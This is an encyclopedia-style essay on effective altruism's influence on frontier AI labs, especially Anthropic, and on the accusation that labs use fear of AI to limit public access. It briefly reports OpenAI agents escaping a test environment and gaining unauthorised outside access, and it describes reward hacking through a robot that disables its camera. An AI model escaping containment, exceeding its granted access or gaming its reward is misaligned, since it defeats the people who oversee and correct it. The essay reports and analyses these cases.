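# Effective Altruism, Frontier AI Labs, and the Charge That Fear Is Used to Limit Public Access

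## What the dispute is about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It began with global poverty and later took up the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity. Some of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems have drawn people and money from the movement. Critics accuse those companies, above all Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of exaggerating the dangers of AI to keep powerful models in few hands. Defenders reply that the companies believe their own warnings and that events have often confirmed those warnings. By the autumn of 2026, the dispute had reached the top of the US government. Donald Trump had called catastrophic warnings about AI a hoax, and official Defense Department accounts had spread a slogan setting Americanism against effective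 altruism, according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026).

### From a drowning child to the far future

Effective altruism traces its ideas to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a death. Singer notes that the principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help but don't. If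 he is right, we also ought to help a stranger ten thousand miles away, and giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people had thought of it as generosity.

A duty to prevent suffering raises the practical question of which gifts prevent the most. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does with the money it receives. Earlier evaluators had looked mainly at overheads and executive pay, according to a philosopher quoted in an AFP explainer in The Standard. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Giving What We Can's guide to Singer's essay, credits the essay with helping to inspire the modern effective giving movement. The name "effective altruism"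 dates from 2011.

*Effective Altruism*, by the philosophers Pummer and MacAskill (2019), defines EA as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it, without violating moral constraints such as those against lying and stealing. It illustrates the appeal with GiveWell's estimate that bednets prevent a death from malaria for around $3,500, while the US government typically spends around $9.5 million to save a life. The definition does not mention AI. Members are supposed to choose among causes by asking where a given sum or career would do the most good, whoever the beneficiaries are. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends the movement, told AFP that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and he called the last the most controversial.

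Concern with catastrophe owes a good deal to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. Longtermists apply Singer's point about distance in space to distance in time. They worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Pummer and MacAskill suggest that around 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth over the next billion years. If so, a donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 future lives in expectation, ten times as many as a donation certain to save a thousand people now. Pummer and MacAskill bring up this kind of reasoning as an objection to EA. They answer that people can reasonably disagree about how to calculate expected good and how much possible future people count, and that EA does not require a particular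 view on either question. An effective altruist can therefore reject longtermism. Someone who expects a catastrophe from AI within a few decades can worry about it for the sake of people already alive, without accepting longtermism.

The movement's interest in AI also came from a neighbouring group, the rationalist community. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Rationalists try to reason better, mostly by using probability, while effective altruism is about doing good. Many people belong to both groups, and both believe preventing extinction should be a top priority, but some members of one want nothing to do with the other. This makes it hard to say who counts as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of the movement, while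 AFP describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. Pummer and MacAskill hold that a person can engage in effective altruism without having heard of the movement.

### Frontier labs and who may use their models

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, translating and answering questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier labs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a model at the frontier one year may look ordinary soon after.

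After training a model, a company has to decide who may use it and on what terms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose components are all public. The dispute over whether fear is used to limit public access mostly concerns four arrangements within that range.

The most permissive of the four is the open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), distinguish this from fully open release, in which the developer also publishes the source code and training data. Open weights help outside researchers study a model and find its flaws. But once copies are circulating, the developer can't withdraw them all or ensure that they receive safety updates,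 as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

With a public service, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets anyone use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, cap the rate of use and close accounts. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, starting with weaker versions or smaller audiences. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Restricted access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to users the developer has approved. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI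 doesn't destroy humanity* recounts that Anthropic opened the first Claude only to selected users, then opened Claude 2 to the general public in July 2023. A company can also mix these arrangements, for instance by selling a model to everyone while reserving one ability for approved customers.

Solaiman describes a tension in every such choice. Keeping a model closed gives more control over harm than opening it does, but it leaves power with whoever holds the model instead of spreading it. One would therefore expect both a cautious company and a greedy one to restrict access. The developer also usually makes the choice itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the best-known proposals for controlled access all leave the decision with the developer. The same company may then declare the danger, set the terms of access and sell the product, which understandably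 makes people suspicious.

### The charge as four claims

In November 2026, shortly after Anthropic had floated on the stock market at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, the conservative outlet Blaze Media published an unusually complete version of the charge. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, puts effective altruism at the root of Anthropic's worldview and dismisses the company's warnings as science fiction. He contends that it uses them to win federal restrictions that would hurt its competitors, especially those who offer open-weight models. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Its writers follow jobs, donations and forum accounts from EA organisations to the groups that campaigned in the summer of 2026 for slower AI development, and infer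 a premeditated effort. Both articles run together four claims:

1. Influence: EA shaped what the labs believe about AI.
2. Exaggeration: the labs' warnings exceed the evidence.
3. Restriction: the labs use the warnings to restrict access to AI.
4. Gain: the restriction benefits those who warn.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. Only the claim of influence is true if founders committed to EA describe their model's dangers exactly as the tests support, sell it to everyone and earn nothing extra from the warnings. Only the claim of exaggeration is true if a company with no ties to EA exaggerates for publicity, announcing that its chatbot could topple governments, then releases it to everyone and gains nothing. Only the claim of restriction is true if a company with no ties to EA finds in careful tests that its model can break into payment systems, cites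 the finding, limits the model to approved banks and loses most of its revenue. Only the claim of gain is true if a company with no ties to EA and a record of sober warnings rations its model only because it has too few chips, then finds that scarcity lets it charge more.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and critics often offer evidence for one as though it supported another. Wilcox lists early investors in Anthropic with links to EA, which is some evidence of influence, though a company need not adopt its investors' views. He also cites the company's valuation, but this is weak evidence that it gains from restricting access, since customers may simply like the product. Showing such a gain would require comparing what the company earns with what it would have earned had it sold more freely. Neither fact helps to establish whether a particular warning goes beyond the evidence. The Stanford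 Review's case has the same gap. Its writers argue that campaigners exploited an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The Review accepts that the escape happened, and who paid the campaigners does not change that.

The claim about restriction also covers both companies that limit their own models and companies that persuade lawmakers to limit open-weight models. There is more reason to suspect self-interest in the second case, because most of the burden falls on others, whereas a company that limits its own model gives up sales, at least at first.

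Even if all four claims were true, they would not establish what many critics have in mind, that the labs exaggerate in order to gain. A company could take beliefs from EA, overstate a danger in good faith, restrict public access to its model for that reason, and profit without intending to. Whether the exaggeration is deliberate depends on what the people who issue the warning believe.

### Sincerity and accuracy

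A warning is sincere if the people who issue it believe it, and accurate if the danger exists and is as large as they say. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a related distinction in *Truth and Truthfulness*, where Accuracy and Sincerity are the two virtues of a truthful person. Levine explains in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that Williams used Accuracy to mean the effort to work out what is true about the world. Someone can make that effort and still be wrong, so taking care over a warning is different from both believing it and being right about it.

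A hypothetical company announces that its new model can break into hospital networks and that it will therefore sell the model only to approved customers. The announcement could have four different explanations.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The company believes the warning** | Engineers watch the model break into a copy of a hospital network, and outside testers later repeat the result on other networks. | Engineers watch the same break-in but overlook that the copy lacked the defences that hospitals run. Against those defences the model fails. |
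| **The company does not believe the warning** | Executives think the model harmless and make up the threat to raise its price. Outside testers then find that it can do just what the announcement claimed. | Executives know that the model failed every test, and invent the threat so that lawmakers will ban a rival's free model. |

The announcement reads the same in all four cases. Somebody has to test the model to learn whether the danger is real. Finding out whether the company believes its own warning requires its internal messages, or at least a record of conduct that would make no sense if the company were pretending. An email in which an executive admits to inventing the threat would prove insincerity, but the hospitals might still be in danger.

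The company's motive affects how much weight its warning deserves. Suppose that, before the company speaks, an observer puts the chance of real danger at 20 percent. If the company is honest and careful, it might issue a warning in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and in 10 percent where it is not. An observer who hears the warning should then raise the estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69 percent. Suppose instead that the company benefits from warnings and would issue one 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The estimate should then stay at 20 percent. Proof of a selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make it evidence of safety.

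A sincere warning can also be weak evidence. A company of honest but easily frightened people might warn in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 60 percent of harmless ones. An observer who put the chance of danger at 20 percent before the warning should raise it only to about 27 percent afterward. When outsiders can run the test themselves, they learn little more from knowing whether the company is greedy or sincere.

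Motives are hard to judge, and people can believe a warning and also profit from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered a critic by listing choices that had cost the company something, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei himself remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

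The accuracy of warnings is also hard to judge, because many of them concern a possibility. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A year without an attack would not refute such a statement, because it is partly about the limits of the tests. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A warning can therefore prove correct even if it went beyond the evidence available at the time, or prove wrong even if it was well supported.

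Knowing what a model can do is not enough to tell how much harm its release would add beyond the harm people could already do with other tools. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. The invented company may be right that its model can break into hospital networks, but if a free, downloadable model can already break into the same networks, keeping the company's model from the public protects the hospitals very little.

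## How effective altruism reached the labs

The claim that effective altruism influenced the labs is the easiest of the charge's four claims to check, because grants, jobs and voting rights leave records. EA donors funded early work at OpenAI and Anthropic. People with roots in the movement founded Anthropic and held seats on OpenAI's board. Much of the language the labs use to describe AI's dangers comes from writers whom effective altruists were reading years earlier.

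### Money

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended giving $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. Under the terms described in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who by then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

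Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy also questioned OpenAI's launch promise to distribute AI broadly. It thought that broad distribution might reduce the risks, but that institutions might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure against misuse and accidents. It noted that OpenAI's more recent statements fitted the second view. An EA funder was therefore weighing limits on access two years before OpenAI held back GPT-2. However, Karnofsky's plans as a director did not include pressing for secrecy. He meant to encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

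Critics questioned the grant at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum meant little to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for taking the risks seriously. If he was right, the lab gained at least as much respectability from the movement as the movement gained influence over the lab. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* gives a more ordinary explanation, that young organisations often offer board seats to major backers. The same discussion includes a warning that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did.

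The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on existential risk. Moskovitz also invested, as did people from outside the movement such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then among the movement's largest donors, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022.

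About $500 million of the second round came from Bankman-Fried's companies. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers unable to withdraw billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The managers of the bankrupt company sold its nearly 8 percent stake in Anthropic during 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. An investment firm owned by Abu Dhabi was the largest buyer. Bankman-Fried had never had much say over Anthropic, because Amodei gave him non-voting shares and no board seat.

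EA money is now a tiny part of what Anthropic has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus, gives the total as $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Counting every investor in the first two rounds as an effective altruist would put the EA share at half of 1 percent. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the November share offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The early rounds still mattered more than their size suggests, because they funded the company before it had a product to sell.

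### People

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early Anthropic employee who works on Claude's character, was the 67th. People who signed this early probably took the movement's ideas seriously, because it was still small and membership offered little prestige. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, who co-founded the pledge. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

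The habit of pledging has carried over into Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings from the prospectus, which total about 1.7 billion shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price of $83. Eighty percent of that would be about $113 billion, although the count includes stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes but may not own. The founders can choose any causes, but if even a modest part goes to EA organisations, they will be among the movement's largest funders. Some effective altruists already worry that the prospect of this money discourages criticism of the company.

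Less prominent staff often arrived through career advice. MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and has long recommended jobs at Anthropic. Fellowships such as MATS, which Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, including some from the labs. A company that hires through such programmes will employ many people who were worried about catastrophe before they joined. Their warnings are therefore more likely to be sincere, but their agreement is weaker evidence of danger, because people who learned to think about the problem from the same few teachers have not judged it independently.

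### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Anthropic's founders wanted investors to have less control, so they set the company up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public mission against shareholders' interests. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, traces it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who would gradually gain the power to appoint a majority of the board. Trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company, and Anthropic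 pays them only for their time.

| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zachary Robinson, Neil Buddy Shah |
| June 2025 | Bahl, Richard Fontaine, Robinson, Shah |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| October 2026 | Ben Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Christopher Stubbs |

At least four of the first five trustees had ties to the movement. Robinson led one of its umbrella organisations and later the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Amodei.

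The trust's membership then shifted towards government and national security. When Fontaine, who heads a defence think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic cited the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. Robinson and Bahl left in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced their departure along with the appointment of Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar gave up the seat in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs, which raises the question of how independent trustees are of the company they oversee. By October, Shah was the only trustee who had worked for an EA organisation. The others were Fontaine, Stubbs and Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

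Meanwhile, the Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. The Trust had earlier appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps. Their careers were in business rather than in the movement. The Trust therefore controlled the most board seats when the fewest of its trustees were effective altruists.

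Outsiders have disagreed about how much the Trust can do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later and more reassuring reading of the company's charter, concluded that the Trust's special stock lasts until the trustees choose to convert it, and that the company cannot strip the stock of its powers before then. The charter also gave the trustees five days' notice before any sale of half or more of the voting power, a threshold the writer thought too high.

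The share listing in November 2026 made the division of power clearer. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and they decide by majority how to use it. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for small investors, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

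Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss Amodei as chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would need their four directors to agree, replacing any who did not, and those four could then outvote the other three. The founders' share does not count in the election of the Trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the staff who have pledged the most would apparently have the most say. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and he sees the Trust as serving good governance more than AI safety. So if EA beliefs steer the company, they probably do so through the founders.

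### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife helped found a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In its announcement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

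Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to seize or destroy a company because of a theory about extinction.

The vote itself is evidence against that account. The board had six members, so dismissing Altman took four votes, and either Sutskever or D'Angelo could have prevented it by voting no. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. The most detailed case against Altman came from these two senior executives, who were not known as effective altruists.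 The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Safety was part of the quarrel, however. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A director who cared deeply about AI risk would have had particular reason to object to false assurances about safety. Sutskever also testified that, in the days after the dismissal, directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, which he opposed. Toner's complaint and the merger talks help explain why people suspected a plot. But the directors did not claim that any model was too dangerous to release,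 so the episode is poor evidence that effective altruists use such claims to restrict access.

### From existential risk to company policy

The movement's ideas reached the labs partly by turning into ordinary technical problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to warnings about superintelligent AI from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They describe *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei, as the point where these concerns became a research programme. Its co-authors included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano.

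The 2016 paper used the example of a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for speed, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. Researchers call the broken vase a negative side effect and the disabled camera reward hacking. Roytburg and Miller connect the vase with Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips because it was not instructed to preserve anything else. They connect the camera with Yudkowsky's stories of machines that pursue their goals by deception. Engineers can work on either problem without having a view on human extinction, which helped the research spread well beyond the movement.

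Some of this work also made AI easier to sell. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method of training a system on human preferences. People compare two short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one. The system learns to predict these choices and then to behave in ways it predicts people will prefer. Developers later used the method to turn language models into helpful chatbots, including ChatGPT.

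Concern about catastrophe could also lead to very different company policies. The journalist Karen Hao reports that, after GPT-2, Amodei urged OpenAI to build larger language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that a careful lab would gain time over its rivals. Yudkowsky had a similar fear but wanted development to stop. Anthropic responded to the concern with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. The policy drew on work by an evaluation team that Christiano's research centre had set up. That team later became METR, whose independence some critics dispute.

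Roytburg and Miller also measured how closed the field is. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about either AI safety or AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together. About 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two camps.

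Researchers in a field like that may go a long time without meeting a colleague who doubts their assumptions. But Roytburg and Miller's network data do not record who held EA beliefs or took EA money. They base their claim that the movement heavily influenced safety research on intellectual history instead. The two camps are also less separate than the main figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both.

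### The dispute over Anthropic's candour

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Effective altruists were among those who objected most strongly. On the EA Forum they listed the pledges, the early investors, the shared house and the trustees, and they quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, where the couple wrote that they were excited about effective altruism. Several said they would not have complained if she had acknowledged that many people at Anthropic act on EA principles. Some added that a company willing to be evasive about facts anyone could look up might be evasive about more important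 ones.

Others replied that sharing a history with the movement does not make someone a member. People may drop a label because their views change or because it has gained associations they reject, as effective altruism did with fraud after FTX. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the company is far closer to the movement in character than almost any other large business, but far less so than an actual EA organisation. He found the published quotations misleading by themselves, but he also thought a journalist could make almost anyone look bad by picking out their most damning old statements.

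Daniela Amodei could truthfully say that she does not identify with the movement, but it is harder to accept that she had little to tell a reporter about it. Her answers make the company look anxious about its reputation, and its political opponents later gave it more reason to be. But her answers are weak evidence about its safety warnings, because playing down an embarrassing association is different from inventing a danger.

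### Critics inside the movement

Some of the harshest attacks on Anthropic have come from effective altruists who think it is not cautious enough. One long post on the EA Forum calls the company's leadership untrustworthy and urges employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary lab in a race. Its author alleges that Anthropic weakened its safety policy without openly saying so, used severance agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and lobbied to water down safety bills in California and New York. Another writer argues that Amodei and his colleagues had already sped up the industry at OpenAI by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 and publishing their findings on how models improve with size.

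These complaints are hard to reconcile with those of conservative critics such as Wilcox, who accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation. Its EA critics say it resists regulation that fear would justify. Both could be partly right if the company favoured rules that burden its rivals and opposed rules that burden itself. But the two accusations do not fit the claim that one movement decides what Anthropic wants and its members then campaign for it.

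The ties show that Anthropic's founders shared beliefs with EA donors before the company existed. Friendships also gave the founders access to wealthy people who trusted them enough to invest in an unproven business. The ties don't show whether the company followed its own interests or the donors' hopes when the two diverged. Moskovitz, for instance, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' best models. Some employees said afterwards that staying behind the frontier had been a general aim for a while but never a promise.

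Whichever account is right, one of the movement's largest donors did not get the restraint he expected. To show that effective altruism directs Anthropic's decisions, a critic would need a case in which a donor or trustee asked the company to withhold a model and its executives agreed against their own judgement.

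## The arguments that fear serves those who spread it

A company can profit from fear of its product whatever its founders think of effective altruism. Critics have suggested that fear may benefit AI companies by helping to sell their products, bringing in laws that hurt competitors, leaving a few companies in charge of a technology that everyone needs, or drawing attention away from harm that AI already does. Other critics think that people who warn about AI are sincere but have reasoned their way into exaggeration. Opponents of the labs often use these arguments together, although the critics who make them disagree about what the companies believe and whether governments should regulate AI more or less.

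### Danger as advertising

According to the marketing argument, a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) compares the alarm about AI with a moral panic, in which newspapers and politicians stir up fear of an unpopular group out of all proportion to any harm it does. In most panics outsiders raise the alarm, but many of the people warning about AI run or fund the labs, and they ask for vast sums to build what they warn about. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that the alarm works as sophisticated marketing. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, has also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing.

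Critics of a technology can end up advertising it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype about its target and adds to it. For example, a campaigner who warns that a social network can control people's minds is repeating the company's pitch to advertisers. A Vice podcast inspired by Vinsel's essay extended the idea to predictions that AI will kill everyone, and included the remark that people say this when they are selling something.

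Criti-hype can also produce badly aimed laws. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated software that is supposed to read people's emotions as a means of manipulating whole populations. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that this approach misses more ordinary harms, such as those to job applicants. An applicant can lose a job because the software works badly and misreads her face. Campaigners later persuaded the drafters to focus on such harms.

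The suspicion that warnings about AI are advertisements is older than Anthropic. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses critics who thought Elon Musk was raising fears about AI to increase sales. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of this. The reply is not very strong, because $10 million was a small sum for Musk and a donation can also improve a businessman's reputation.

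In a 2024 essay about AI's benefits, Amodei explained why he had mostly talked about risks until then. One reason was that AI companies promoting the benefits "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats this explanation as a way of exempting himself from the charge of hype before adding to the hype. But Amodei also said that he had concentrated on risks to "maximize leverage", or work where he could make the most difference, which someone who believed in the danger would also do.

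Anthropic's stock market listing gave it a more specific reason to impress investors. In December 2025 Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for a possible listing, though a spokesperson said it had made no decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to everyone. That October it announced its plans to go public, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November.

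Anthropic's founders had a great deal to gain. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which comes to about $1.9 billion at $83 each. The shares they kept were worth many times as much. Their promise to give most of their equity to charity makes greed a less likely motive, but a higher share price also gives them more to donate.

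The suspicious timing does not show that fear raised the price. Anthropic's valuation almost doubled between September and November 2025, from $183 billion to around $350 billion, before the public controversy over Mythos. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) credits this growth to demand for the Claude models, particularly the programming tool Claude Code, which the company sold to the general public. Investors also lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value after an October briefing on its finances and again when technology shares fell in November, so they were evidently responding to ordinary financial news. Better evidence for the marketing argument would be a jump in investors' offers immediately after a warning, or an internal message about a warning's publicity value.

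In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Anthropic also warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. The warning is weak evidence about its motive, because US law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares to the public, and shareholders can sue over omissions.

Some dangers make better advertisements than others. A bank might pay more for a model that finds flaws in software, because it can use the model to fix its own. It seems to have less reason to pay more for a model that may ignore its instructions. If the labs' warnings were mainly advertising, the labs would probably emphasize the impressive dangers and keep quiet about the embarrassing ones. Yet OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment, which seems unlikely to attract cautious customers. A critic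 could reply that the admission made the agents sound clever, but counting every disclosure as an advertisement makes the critic's argument impossible to test.

### Rules that keep rivals out

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation. As a rule, he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line in explaining why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. For example, a licensing law that keeps out new competitors might allow five companies to charge each of 100 million customers an extra dollar a year. Each company would gain an average of $20 million a year and have good reason to hire lobbyists, while each customer would lose only a dollar and might never notice.

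Companies lobby more successfully when they have respectable allies. The standard example, which the economist Bruce Yandle gave in 1983, is the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. A politician could please the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' reasons in public.

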